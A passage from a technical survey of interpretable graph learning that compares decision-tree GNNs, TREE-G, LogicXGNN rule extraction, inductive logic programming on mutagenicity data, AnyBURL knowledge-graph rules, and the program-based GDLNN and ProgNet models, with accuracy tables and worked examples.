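| COLLAB | 69 (301) | 70 (36) | 69 (30) | 68 (21) | 67 (22) |

Most of the questions are unnecessary. On Mutagenicity, cutting them from 375 to 50 lowers accuracy by two points, about half the drop caused by switching to trees. The figures for "small losses allowed" may make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the stopping point by hand in an interface that displays the test accuracy.

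The switch to trees lowered accuracy on Mutagenicity by four points, and the cap on tree size may be one reason. Müller and colleagues limited each tree to about 100 answers, so five trees have room for at most 495 questions. The encoder needs only a few because there are just 14 types of atom, which suggests that the other trees were close to the cap. Errors may also build up, because each tree learned from the inputs that the original network received but in use gets the output of the tree before it, including that tree's mistakes. The papers don't test either explanation.

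### Too many features

The method performs poorly on citation networks, where the gap is 19 points on Cora and 16 on Citeseer. On ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network with 40 classes, GIN and the network with states (50 in this case) both reached 68%, but the trees reached only 28%.

On Cora, the encoder has to reduce 1,433 words to ten states. A tree with 100 answers contains 99 questions, so it can use at most 99 words, whereas a neural network can combine weak evidence from all 1,433. The trees were also hard to read, because even after pruning they often had paths of 20 or more questions. Accuracy on Pubmed fell by only three points despite its 500 features, so the number of features doesn't fully explain the losses. Müller and colleagues suggest compressing the features first, for example by clustering, but the reader would then need to understand the clusters.

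### TREE-G

Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *TREE-G*, do without a neural network altogether. The whole graph goes down a single decision tree, and each question can involve the edges. For graph classification, a question has the form

$$\text{AGG}\big((A^d \circ M(S))\, f_k\big) > \theta$$

The vector $f_k$ lists the value of feature $k$ for every node, and the matrix $A$ shows which nodes are linked. Multiplying $f_k$ by $A$ gives each node the sum of its neighbours' values, and multiplying by $A^d$ gives the sum of the values at the ends of all $d$-step walks from that node. AGG then takes the sum, mean, minimum or maximum of these numbers for comparison with a threshold $\theta$. The mask $M(S)$ keeps only walks that start or end (or both) in a chosen subset $S$ of the nodes.

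TREE-G's new idea is to apply a question to only a subset of the nodes. There are far too many subsets to try, and a list of atoms from one molecule means nothing in another, so TREE-G takes its subsets from earlier questions. Each question splits the nodes it covers into those that exceed the threshold and those that don't, and any later question on the same path can be limited to either group.

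Suppose a tree has to find nitro groups, in which a nitrogen is bonded to two oxygens. It might first check whether any atom has at least two oxygen neighbours. Glycine, an amino acid with no nitro group, passes because of a carbon in its acid group. If an ordinary tree then checks whether the molecule contains nitrogen, glycine passes again because it has a nitrogen elsewhere. TREE-G can test for nitrogen *only among the atoms that have at least two oxygen neighbours*, which rules glycine out.

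TREE-G can also count walks that return to their starting point. Two triangles have 12 such walks of length three and a ring of six nodes has none, so one question about this count separates two graphs that message passing can't tell apart. However, the experiments allowed walks of at most two steps, which ruled this question out. The experiments also ignored edge features, so the trees couldn't use bond types.

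The accuracy figures are for ensembles of these trees, not single trees. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues built the ensembles by gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones and the trees' outputs are added together. The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column is for the best of five GNNs, and the next two are for TREE-G ensembles with parts of the method switched off.

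| Dataset | Best GNN | No edges, no subsets | Edges, no subsets | Full TREE-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 86.1 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 91.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 72.2 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| PROTEINS | 73.5 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 75.6 |
| NCI1 | 79.1 | 70.4 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| PTC | 67.1 | 54.5 | 59.0 | 59.1 |
| ENZYMES | 61.2 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 59.6 |
| Cora | 83.1 | 80.3 | 80.8 | 83.5 |
| Citeseer | 75.1 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 74.5 |
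| Pubmed | 79.4 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Cornell | 74.0 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 73.0 |

The ensembles beat all five GNNs on four of the ten datasets and come within about two points on another four. The subsets help most on Mutagenicity, where the edges add almost nothing without them. The citation-network results aren't comparable with GraphChef's because Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used Kipf and Welling's split, which has far fewer labelled papers.

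TREE-G's lead on Mutagenicity is almost 11 points in this comparison, but only two points over the GIN in the GraphChef paper, which reached 81% with 16 numbers per node. The GIN tested against TREE-G had 32 or 64 numbers per node, yet reached only 69.4%.

More importantly, these ensembles are too large for anyone to read. They consist of 20 or 50 trees, each up to ten questions deep. A full tree of that depth has 1,023 questions, so 50 could have more than 51,000. To explain a prediction, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues score each graph node by how often it appears in the subsets that the trees used, giving more weight to trees that contributed more to the output. For a molecule, the result is a heat map of important atoms, the same kind of explanation that post-hoc tools provide for neural networks.

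A single TREE-G tree would be readable, but the paper gives no accuracy for one. Comparing TREE-G with GraphChef gives a rough idea. On Mutagenicity, GraphChef's plain tree reached 71%, and the TREE-G ensemble without edges or subsets, which uses similar information, reached 77%. The corresponding figures were 83% and 86.1% on MUTAG, and 74% and 73.4% on PROTEINS. Boosting may therefore account for up to six points of TREE-G's accuracy, so TREE-G's 83% on Mutagenicity shouldn't count as the accuracy of a readable model.

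### Rules from a finished network

Müller and colleagues designed their network to be convertible. LogicXGNN, by contrast, can start with any trained GNN. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, extract rules from it in four steps:

1. For each node in the training graphs, record the shape of its neighbourhood, going out as many links as the network has rounds. Features don't count, so two nodes with the same arrangement of links around them get the same code.
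2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the pooled vector $h_G$, and note which coordinates it uses and at what thresholds. Apply the same thresholds to the vector of each individual node, which gives the node a short string of yes-or-no values.
3. Treat each combination of shape and string as a predicate, a property that a graph has if at least one of its nodes has it. Fit a second tree that predicts the label from the predicates. Its branches are the rules.
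4. Translate the strings, which still refer to the network's hidden coordinates, back into input features. For each shape, another tree learns conditions such as "the central node is of type A".

In the paper's small example, the final rule labels a graph 1 if any node has exactly two links, and 0 otherwise.

The second step is the least reliable because its thresholds come from $h_G$, an average over all the nodes, and a threshold that separates averages well may not separate individual nodes meaningfully. The fourth step then has to approximate the result.

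Geng and colleagues mainly measure how often the rules agree with the network on test graphs, with an adjustment for unequal class sizes. Agreement was 85.3% on BBBP, 81.4% on Mutagenicity, 74.2% on IMDB-B and 73.8% on NCI1. These are the best results over several tree depths, so they may be a little high. GraphTrail, an earlier method, still scored well below them, with 50.0%, 65.9%, 35.4% and 60.0% in the same order.

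How often a set of rules agrees with a network doesn't determine how accurate the rules are. On a two-class problem, for example, rules that agree 81% of the time with a network that is 80% accurate could be anywhere from 61% to 99% accurate. They are 99% accurate if every disagreement corrects one of the network's mistakes, and 61% accurate if every disagreement replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the disagreements are unrelated to the network's mistakes, the rules are about 69% accurate. Rule-based classifiers should therefore be judged by their accuracy on the true labels.

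### When extraction stops being post-hoc

The same set of rules can be a post-hoc explanation or an inherently interpretable model, depending on whether the network or the rules make the predictions. Geng and colleagues describe LogicXGNN as a post-hoc method, which is accurate if the network makes them. On Mutagenicity, the rules would then be wrong about the network's prediction for nearly a fifth of the molecules. If a user instead replaced the network with the rules, the rules would be the model, so their explanations would be exact and their agreement with the network would no longer matter.

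This works only if the rules can run without the network. GraphChef's trees can, and so can LogicXGNN's rules once the fourth step has translated them, because a program can then check every predicate directly against the graph. TreeX, introduced in *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025), still needs the network because it replaces only the pooling step with rules. It keeps the trained message-passing layers and the final classifier, so its predictions depend on vectors that nobody can read.

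The data used to learn the rules also matters. LogicXGNN builds its table of predicates only from training graphs that the network classified correctly, where the network's prediction matches the true label. The second tree therefore learns the true labels, but its training data leaves out the graphs that the network misclassified. Someone who wanted a classifier rather than an explanation could put those graphs back. GraphChef's trees start as imitations of the network, but its pruning checks accuracy on the true labels, which brings them closer to such a classifier.

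Even when the rules are themselves the model, they can include unnecessary conditions. A LogicXGNN predicate covers a node's entire neighbourhood, which in a molecule can include ten or more atoms after three rounds of message passing, many of them irrelevant. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, raise this objection and reverse the order of the steps. For each node, they first find a minimal set of features on particular nodes that guarantees the network's prediction, then fit decision trees to these sets. They report compact rules that agree closely with the network, but so far only for simple graph convolution, a simplified version of GCN.

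## Logic programs learned from molecules and knowledge graphs

In the 1990s, long before GNNs became popular, researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) learned readable programs from the same 188 compounds that now make up MUTAG. ILP is a form of program synthesis in which the programs are sets of if-then rules. Later systems use similar rules to predict missing links in knowledge graphs, a task that PL4XGL's experiments did not include.

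### Atoms and bonds as facts

An ILP system receives background knowledge $B$ and examples $E$, and searches for a hypothesis $H$ that explains the examples when combined with the background knowledge:

$$B \wedge H \models E$$

The symbol $\models$ means "logically implies". For molecules, the background knowledge is a list of atoms and bonds. Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996), in *Theories for mutagenicity*, wrote them like this:

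```
atm(d2, d2_1, c, 22, 0.067)
bond(d2, d2_1, d2_2, 7)
```

The first fact describes an atom in compound d2, a carbon of type 22 (aromatic) with a partial electric charge of 0.067. The second describes a bond of type 7 (also aromatic) between that atom and another. Such facts are another notation for a graph with features on its nodes and edges.

Background knowledge can also include definitions. Srinivasan and colleagues defined nitro groups, methyl groups, several kinds of ring, and three ways to join three benzene rings. A learned rule can then use "contains a nitro group" as a single condition. Some of the definitions require something to be absent, which GDL can't express. For example, three benzene rings form a straight row only if there is no bond between the two places where the rings join.

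The learned rules are Horn clauses, each with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold. If the clauses describe active compounds, a compound counts as active when at least one clause matches it and inactive otherwise. Unlike PL4XGL's programs, the clauses need no ranking, but the only explanation for an "inactive" label is that no clause matched.

A logic program can also refer to itself. *Learning and reasoning with graph data* illustrates this with a toy program meant to detect carbon rings of any size. It defines a carbon path as two bonded carbons, or a carbon path with one more carbon attached to the end. A ring is then a path that ends where it started. GDL would need a separate program for each ring size.

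Taken literally, however, the toy program accepts any molecule with two bonded carbons. Different variables can stand for the same atom, so a path can go to a neighbouring atom and straight back. GDL rules this out by requiring different variables to stand for different nodes. In ordinary logic programs the author has to add this requirement, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for the two oxygens in their nitro group.

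### Progol's search

Srinivasan and colleagues used a system called Progol. Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, describes its search, which builds a program one clause at a time:

1. Take the next example that the program doesn't yet explain.
2. Build the most specific clause that explains it.
3. Search for a better clause, starting with no conditions and adding them one at a time from the most specific clause.
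4. Add the best clause to the program, remove every example it explains, and go back to step 1.

One of Muggleton's small examples illustrates step 2. The statement to explain is that X is nice if X is a dog, and the background knowledge is that all dogs are pets and all pets are animals. The most specific clause includes every condition that follows from these facts, so it says that X is nice if X is a dog, a pet and an animal. Dropping conditions gives the candidates for step 3, such as "all pets are nice".

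For a molecule, the most specific clause lists its atoms and bonds, with variables in place of the atoms' names. PL4XGL's bottom-up search starts from a similar description and deletes parts of it. Progol instead starts with no conditions and adds them from the description. Every condition it can add is true of the molecule, so it spends no time on clauses that don't match the molecule.

This makes the search much smaller. For the mutagenicity work, *Inverting Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 2018) reports about 35 million possible clauses with up to three conditions on atoms and bonds. The most specific clause had an average of 25 conditions plus its conclusion. That left about 2,500 candidates, roughly the number of ways to choose up to three of the 25 conditions.

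Progol scores a clause by compression, the amount by which it shortens the description of the data. For example, a clause with one conclusion and two conditions has length 3. If it explains 20 examples that would otherwise need one fact each, the saving is 20 − 3 = 17. A long clause that explains only two examples saves nothing, so the score discourages rules that fit a few molecules by accident. PL4XGL's constant $\epsilon$ has a similar purpose, but it doesn't penalise length.

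Step 3 is also less likely to get stuck than PL4XGL's greedy search. Adding a condition can never make a clause explain more examples, which limits how high any clause further down a branch can score. Progol keeps track of the unexplored branches and stops only when none of them could contain a clause that scores higher than the best one found so far. Muggleton proves that this returns the clause with the highest compression among those the search can reach. However, the search considers conditions in a fixed order, so it can't reach every clause, and Muggleton gives an example of a useful one it misses. The user also has to limit the length of clauses to keep the search manageable.

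Because of step 4, Progol does not need a separate search for every training molecule, whereas PL4XGL does. But Progol has to run its searches one after another, and the final program can depend on the order of the examples.

### The mutagenicity studies

The compounds came from a 1991 chemistry paper by Debnath and colleagues, who had measured how strongly 230 nitro compounds caused mutations in bacteria. They fitted a linear regression to 188 of the compounds and found that the other 42 were not suited to linear regression. The ILP researchers kept the two groups separate. In the group of 188, 125 compounds were active, compared with only 13 in the group of 42.

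Debnath and colleagues' regression used four numbers for each compound. Two were general chemical properties: hydrophobicity (how much the compound prefers an oily solvent to water) and the energy of its lowest unoccupied electron orbital. The other two were yes-or-no indicators that the chemists had designed for these compounds. One marked compounds with three or more fused rings, and the other marked five compounds called acenthrylenes, which were much less active than expected.

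Srinivasan and colleagues gave every method the two general properties. They also gave the indicators to regression, a neural network and the decision-tree program CART. They gave Progol the atoms and bonds instead, with or without the definitions of rings and groups. The table shows the accuracy in percent, estimated by cross-validation.

| Method | Information about structure | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
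|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Chemists' indicators | 89 | 67 |
| Neural network | Chemists' indicators | 89 | 69 |
| CART | Chemists' indicators | 88 | 83 |
| Progol | Atoms and bonds | 82 | 83 |
| Progol | Atoms, bonds, rings and groups | 88 | 83 |
| Linear regression | None | 85 | 67 |
| Neural network | None | 86 | 64 |
| CART | None | 82 | 83 |
| Always the larger class | None | 66 | 69 |

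Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether ILP would clearly beat methods that rely on a fixed list of features, and it did not. On the 188 compounds, Progol needed the definitions of rings and groups to match the other methods. But those definitions come from general chemistry, while the indicators required experts to study these particular compounds. Without the indicators, the other methods fell two to six points behind Progol, though each figure had a standard error of two or three points, so most of that lead could be chance.

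Of the 42 compounds, Progol correctly classified all those that regression did, plus seven more. Regression was slightly less accurate on this set than always guessing "inactive".

King, Sternberg and Srinivasan (1995), in *Relating Chemical Activity to Structure*, print some of the rules. In this study Progol learned to recognise the *inactive* compounds among the 188, without the definitions of rings and groups. It reached 84% with a program of four clauses. One of them, with the variables renamed, is

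```
inactive(M) :- atm(M, X, c, 10, Q), logp(M, H), lteq(H, 2.070).
```

In English, the rule is that a compound is inactive if it contains an aliphatic carbon atom (one outside any aromatic ring) and its hydrophobicity is at most 2.070. A chemist can understand and question this rule far more easily than PL4XGL's mostly blank nine-atom pattern, largely because PL4XGL's inputs didn't include hydrophobicity. The extra inputs also mean that these accuracies aren't comparable with those of GNNs on MUTAG.

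Progol's program for the 42 compounds was a single clause describing a five-membered aromatic ring with a conjugated double bond. Srinivasan and colleagues present this structure as a new warning sign for mutagenicity. They suggest that the double bond stabilises the ring, giving the compound more time to reach its target. But CART achieved the same accuracy by testing only whether hydrophobicity is below 1.195. One method was right and the other wrong on only two of the compounds. The accuracies therefore give no reason to prefer the ring over the threshold, and only further laboratory tests could show whether the ring matters.

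CART's tree for the 188 MUTAG compounds first splits on whether a compound has three or more fused rings, an indicator that chemists created in 1991. DT+GNN's rule for MUTAG, which counts branching atoms, is close to the same test. This agreement with what chemists already knew is some evidence that the rule reflects chemistry.

King and colleagues calculated that an ordinary learning method would need a table with 1,055,947 columns for 230 compounds to have all the information that Progol could use, including one column for each type of atom and each possible pair of bonded types. Learning from such a table was infeasible at the time. GNNs later avoided the problem in another way, by computing features from the graph during training.

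### What Popper changed

Progol chooses one clause before searching for the next, so it can learn several narrow clauses where one or two broader ones would be enough. It also has difficulty learning recursive programs, whose clauses only work together. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, which tests whole programs and uses each failure to rule out others.

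If a program matches a negative example, it is too general, and every more general program will match that example too. If it misses a positive example, it is too specific, and every more specific program will miss that example too. Popper turns each failure into a constraint that removes those programs from the search without testing them.

Cropper and Morel demonstrate this with eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list. The positive examples are the names "laura" and "penelope" with their last letters, and the negative examples include "emma" with the letter m. The first candidate returns the first letter. It gets both positive examples wrong, so Popper discards it along with two more specific candidates. The next returns the second letter, which is right for "laura" and "penelope" but gives m for "emma". Popper discards this program and two more general ones, so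 two tests have eliminated six of the eight candidates. The next candidate reverses the list and returns the first letter, which is correct.

Popper tries short programs first, so it returns the smallest program that fits all the examples, if one exists within the user's limits. Progol's guarantee covers only one clause at a time, so the whole program it returns may not be the smallest.

The original Popper required a program to fit every example, a serious limitation for data like MUTAG. When some compounds are mislabelled or borderline, the best available program may match a few negative examples, and Popper would have rejected it. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) adapts the constraints to noisy data. Cropper and Morel's own experiments were on toy games, robot strategies and lists, so they don't show how well this kind of search would work on molecules.

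### From paths to rules in a knowledge graph

A molecule has a few dozen atoms, but a knowledge graph can have tens of thousands of entities, all in one connected graph. The task also differs, because the system has to rank the possible answers to a query such as (Einstein, bornIn, ?).

AnyBURL learns Horn rules for this task from random walks. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, describe how it works, using languages as an example. The details below fill in their example:

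1. Pick a known fact, such as speaks(Bob, Dutch).
2. Walk at random along the links from Bob. One walk goes to the Netherlands, where Bob lives, and then to Dutch, which is spoken there.
3. Replace the names on the path with variables.

The result is the rule

$$\text{speaks}(X, Z) \leftarrow \text{livesIn}(X, Y),\ \text{isSpokenIn}(Z, Y)$$

which means that people speak the languages of the place where they live. AnyBURL can also keep some of the names, as in "anyone who lives in the Netherlands speaks Dutch". It even learns rules with no conditions, which always give the same answer, such as "everyone speaks English".

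Like PL4XGL's bottom-up search, AnyBURL generalises from a specific example, but it starts from a short path instead of a whole graph and generalises in one step instead of testing one edit after another. It can therefore produce a huge number of rules quickly. The user can stop it at any time and use the rules found so far. While it runs, it uses reinforcement learning to give more computing time to the rule types and path lengths that have produced good rules.

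AnyBURL requires different variables to stand for different entities, as GDL does. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) argues from experiments that all rule-based systems for knowledge graph completion should do the same. For example, a rule might predict that two people are siblings if they have the same parent. For a parent with three children, the rule correctly predicts six ordered pairs of siblings. If both variables could stand for the same child, it would also predict that each child is their own sibling, and only six of its nine predictions would be right.

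### A rule with counts

The confidence of a rule is the share of its predictions that are already in the graph:

$$\text{conf} = \frac{\text{pairs for which the conditions and the conclusion hold}}{\text{pairs for which the conditions hold}}$$

Suppose the conditions of the language rule hold for 200 person-language pairs, and the graph already records that the person speaks the language in 150 of them. The rule's support is 150, and its confidence is 150/200, or 0.75. Confidence is PL4XGL's quality score without the constant $\epsilon$. Counting every pair can take too long in a large graph, so AnyBURL estimates the confidence from a random sample.

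Some of the other 50 predictions may be correct, because the graph may not record every language a person speaks. AMIE, another rule learner, partly corrects for this by ignoring people for whom the graph records no language. If 20 of the 50 predictions involve such people, the adjusted confidence is 150/180, or 0.83.

To answer a query, AnyBURL scores each candidate by the highest confidence among the rules that support it. Suppose the query is which language Alice speaks. Alice lives in Brazil, so the rule above gives Portuguese a score of 0.75. Three other rules, based on Alice's parents, school and colleagues, each support Spanish with a confidence of 0.70. Portuguese still ranks first, because AnyBURL doesn't combine the confidences of the three rules for Spanish. PL4XGL's prediction rule ignores weaker evidence in the same way.

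The explanation for Portuguese consists of the rule, which was right in 150 of 200 cases, and the facts that satisfied it, namely that Alice lives in Brazil and Portuguese is spoken in Brazil. Anyone can check this against the graph. The explanation fully accounts for the score of 0.75 but, like PL4XGL's explanations, doesn't show why no other answer scored higher.

### Accuracy against embeddings and graph networks

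Two datasets dominate the comparisons. FB15k-237 contains general facts about subjects such as people, places and films, with 14,541 entities and 237 types of link. WN18RR contains relations between English words, with 40,943 entities and 11 types of link. Researchers hide some of the facts and check where each correct answer appears in the system's ranking. They first remove other known correct answers, so that a system doesn't lose points for ranking those highly.

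The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, averaged over all queries. If the correct answers to three queries come 1st, 2nd and 10th, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Hits@1 is the share of queries with the correct answer in first place, which is one in three in this example.

Embedding models represent each entity as a vector and each type of link as an operation on vectors. In TransE, an early example, the operation is addition, so the vector for Einstein plus the vector for "born in" should be close to the vector for Ulm. The model learns all the vectors from the known facts. It can't handle entities that were absent during training because it has no vectors for them, whereas rules that don't name specific entities still work on new ones.

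Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, introduced NBFNet, a GNN that works with paths, as AnyBURL does. For a query about entity $u$, it places a starting vector on $u$ and then passes messages along the links:

$$h^{(t)}(u,v) = \Big(\bigoplus_{(x,r,v)} h^{(t-1)}(u,x) \otimes w_q(x,r,v)\Big) \oplus h^{(0)}(u,v)$$

Here $w_q(x,r,v)$ is a vector for the link of type $r$ from $x$ to $v$. The vector also depends on the type of link in the query. The operation $\otimes$ extends a path by one link, and $\oplus$ combines all the paths that arrive at $v$. After $t$ rounds, the vector at $v$ summarises every path of up to $t$ links from $u$, without listing them one by one. If $\otimes$ is ordinary multiplication and $\oplus$ is ordinary addition, the formula covers NeuralLP and DRUM, two earlier systems that learn weighted logical rules. NBFNet replaces these operations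 with more flexible learned ones.

The table compares MRR scores. RotatE is a widely used embedding model that rotates vectors instead of shifting them. The AnyBURL scores are from Eiter and colleagues, who ran it for an hour.

| Method | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 0.332 | 0.496 |
| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.476 |
| NBFNet | 0.415 | 0.551 |

AnyBURL scores slightly below RotatE on one dataset and slightly above it on the other. NBFNet beats AnyBURL by 0.083 on FB15k-237 and 0.055 on WN18RR. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, NBFNet improved Hits@1 on knowledge graphs by a relative average of 18% over the best earlier methods.

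These gaps are approximate because the scores come from separate studies. Eiter and colleagues' 2026 paper has recent results for AnyBURL but doesn't test any neural models. It also counts only the top 100 answers, which lowers AnyBURL's MRR very slightly. Ties could raise the MRR by more, because the paper's formula gives a correct answer the best place among those it ties with. For example, if Alice lived in Belgium, the language rule would give Dutch, French and German the same score, and a correct answer among them would rank first of the three.

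NBFNet's lead may come partly from how the two systems combine evidence. NBFNet can add up many weak paths to the same answer, while AnyBURL uses only the strongest rule. Adding up paths also makes NBFNet's answers harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues display the most relevant paths for a prediction, which are easy to read, but the network's score also depends on all the paths left out.

### How many rules can anyone read?

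Each AnyBURL rule is short, but there are very many. Eiter and colleagues' figures work out to about 6.2 million rules for FB15k-237, or 23 for every fact in the training data. They point out that no expert could realistically review so many, and they test how much they can shorten the list.

This table shows the MRR when they keep only the rules with the highest support. The larger rule counts are approximate.

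| Share of rules kept | FB15k-237: rules | FB15k-237: MRR | WN18RR: rules | WN18RR: MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.2 million | 0.332 | 70,000 | 0.496 |
| 10% | 620,000 | 0.324 | 7,000 | 0.491 |
| 1% | 62,000 | 0.295 | 700 | 0.483 |
| About 0.1% | 5,338 | 0.200 | 64 | 0.418 |

On WN18RR, 64 rules are enough for an MRR of 0.418, and a person could read them all in one sitting. Stopping AnyBURL once it had found 64 rules gave only 0.131, so it is better to learn many rules first and then choose among them. The rule set for FB15k-237 is much harder to shrink because the dataset has over 20 times as many link types, each of which needs its own rules. Keeping 5,338 rules still lowers the MRR by 40%.

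Choosing rules by confidence instead of support works badly. With the top 1% by confidence, the MRR on FB15k-237 falls to 0.106, and AMIE's adjusted confidence does no better, at 0.092. Eiter and colleagues found that the rules selected by adjusted confidence do very well on the queries they can answer, with an MRR of 0.606, but produce the correct answer for only 15% of queries, compared with 89% for the rules with the highest support. A rule that has been right three times out of three has perfect confidence even though it will seldom be useful.

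## Programs as inputs to a second model

PL4XGL and AnyBURL use a single program or rule to decide each answer. This keeps explanations short, but it ignores useful evidence when many moderately reliable patterns support the same answer. Several newer systems pass all the pattern matches to a second model, which learns how to weigh them. People can still read the patterns, but they can follow the prediction only if the second model is readable too.

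### GDLNN: one yes-or-no feature per program

Jeon and Park's GDLNN mines one program for each training graph, as PL4XGL does, and keeps the $k$ programs with the highest scores. It then describes every graph by a list of $k$ numbers, with a 1 for each program that matches and a 0 for each that doesn't. A multilayer perceptron predicts the graph's label from this list.

The example has four small graphs and two programs. The first program describes a path of three nodes whose values are between 3 and 4, exactly 2, and exactly 1. The second describes a path that starts and ends with a 1 and has any value from 0 to 5 in the middle. Both graphs with label 1 match only the first program, so each becomes (1, 0). Both graphs with label 2 match only the second and become (0, 1), so the network can easily separate the two labels.

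On real data, the network can learn combinations that PL4XGL's prediction rule can't express. For example, it can predict "mutagenic" if one pattern is present and another is absent, or if at least three of ten weak warning signs are present. It can also predict the class that many good programs support, even when a single program for another class scores slightly higher. GDLNN was at least as accurate as PL4XGL on all nine datasets that Jeon and Park tested.

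A 1 doesn't show how often a pattern occurs. Jeon and Park describe a variant that replaces it with the number of valuations that satisfy the program. With one program for "an oxygen" and another for "a chlorine", a network could subtract one count from the other and detect "more oxygens than chlorines", which no single GDL program can express. But the number of valuations can be higher than the number of occurrences. A program for a ring of six carbons fits a single benzene ring in 12 ways, with six starting points and two directions. Jeon and Park kept the yes-or-no version because counting takes longer.

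### A post-hoc step returns

The perceptron isn't readable, even though the programs are, so GDLNN needs a separate tool to explain its predictions. Jeon and Park use LIME, a general-purpose explanation method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input list of 0s and 1s and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The features with the largest weights in the linear model are the important ones.

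This is easier to understand than an explanation of an ordinary GNN, because each important feature is a program that a chemist can look up. But LIME, like SubgraphX, creates some altered inputs that are unlike any real graph. Suppose one program describes a nitrogen and another describes a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens. No molecule can match the second without matching the first, yet LIME can switch the first off and leave the second on. The network's output for this impossible molecule can influence the explanation.

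Jeon and Park next turn the important programs into a subgraph. They remove nodes from the graph as long as every important program that matched still matches. Because GDL is monotonic, removing nodes can't create new matches, but it can destroy matches of the programs that LIME left out, which may change the network's prediction. GDLNN therefore lacks PL4XGL's guarantee of perfect fidelity. Its explanations still gave a better balance of fidelity and sparsity than SubgraphX's explanations of GIN on every dataset except BBBP, where the result was mixed.

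The number of programs also matters, because a chemist could work through five but not a thousand. The validation results determine $k$, which can range from 1% to 100% of the number of training graphs, or about 35 to 3,500 programs for Mutagenicity. In the experiments, LIME selected between 5 and 1,000 features.

A simpler second model, such as a logistic regression, would not have required LIME. In a logistic regression, each program has one fixed weight, and the weights of the matching programs add up to the model's score. Jeon and Park don't report results for one, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the perceptron's extra layers contribute.

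### Choosing a vocabulary

ProgNet, the 2026 successor to GDLNN, changes both the choice of programs and the model that combines them. GDLNN's method of taking the highest-scoring programs can fill the list with near-copies of one good pattern. ProgNet builds its list, called the vocabulary, one program at a time. At each step it adds the program with the highest value of

$$\frac{|([\![P]\!] \setminus C) \cap T_\ell|}{|[\![P]\!]|}$$

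Here $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of training graphs that program $P$ matches, $T_\ell$ is the set with the program's label, and $C$ is the set that the vocabulary already covers. The numerator counts the matched graphs that have the program's label and that the vocabulary doesn't yet cover, and the denominator counts all matched graphs.

Suppose program A matches 40 mutagenic molecules and nothing else, B matches 38 of the same 40, and C matches 30 other molecules, 27 of them mutagenic. A and B have the highest precision, but together they cover only 40 molecules. Under ProgNet's rule, once A is in the vocabulary, B's value drops to 0 because it matches no new molecules. C's value is 27/30, or 0.9, so ProgNet adds C, and A and C together cover 70 molecules.

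How the programs are chosen makes a big difference on some datasets. On Mutagenicity, Jeon and colleagues found that ProgNet's vocabulary matched 99% of the test graphs, while a list of the same size chosen by precision matched 38%. They also measured how varied each set of programs was. For each pair of programs, they divided the number of test graphs that both match by the number that at least one matches, then subtracted the average across pairs from 1, so a higher score means less overlap. On MUTAG, ProgNet's vocabulary scored 0.86, while the list chosen by precision scored 0 because all its programs matched exactly the same test molecules. ProgNet's vocabulary scored lower only on NCI1, where it got 0.88 and the other list got 0.94.

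ProgNet's selection rule doesn't reward a program for covering many graphs, so a program that correctly matches a single new molecule has a value of 1 and is added before C. The constant $\epsilon$ discourages such programs during mining, but the selection rule has no equivalent. A graph also counts as covered when a program with the wrong label matches it, and no other program then gets credit for matching it with the right label. If the vocabulary covers the whole training set before it reaches its target size, every remaining program has a value of 0 and the rule can't rank them.

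Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation. ProgNet chooses the vocabulary before training the network, so it may discard programs that would have been useful to the network.

### ProgNet's sum

ProgNet calculates a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest. The logit of class $c$ for graph $G$ is

$$f_c(G) = \sum_{P} e_P(G)\,\big(v_c^\top h_P\big)\big(h_G^\top W h_P\big)$$

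where $e_P(G)$ is 1 if program $P$ matches the graph and 0 if it doesn't. Each program has a learned vector $h_P$, and each class has a learned vector $v_c$. Multiplying these together gives the first factor, the class alignment, which is the same for every graph. The second factor, the instance context, depends on the graph through $h_G$, the pooled vector from a GNN, and a learned matrix $W$.

Each class's logit is the sum of the matching programs' contributions alone. Each program's contribution is therefore exact, whereas LIME's weights are estimates. If two programs match and contribute 6 and 4 to the predicted class, its logit is 10.

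However, a contribution to one logit doesn't show which class a program favours. Here is an invented case with two programs, A and B:

| | Context | Alignment with "mutagenic" | Alignment with "non-mutagenic" | Contribution to "mutagenic" | Contribution to "non-mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 10 | 8 |

The prediction is "mutagenic". A adds more to the other class than to this one, and without A the lead of "mutagenic" would grow from 2 to 5. But Jeon and colleagues explain a prediction by the contributions to the predicted class, so A would appear to be the strongest evidence for "mutagenic". Subtracting one class's contributions from the other's would fix this, which is easy with the formula.

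The context factor is harder to interpret because it comes from a neural network. Jeon and colleagues use a GCN with one round of message passing and average the vectors of all the nodes, which gives a result as unreadable as any other pooled vector. The context factor determines how much each program counts and can also reverse the sign of its contribution, so the same program can raise a class's logit for one molecule and lower it for another.

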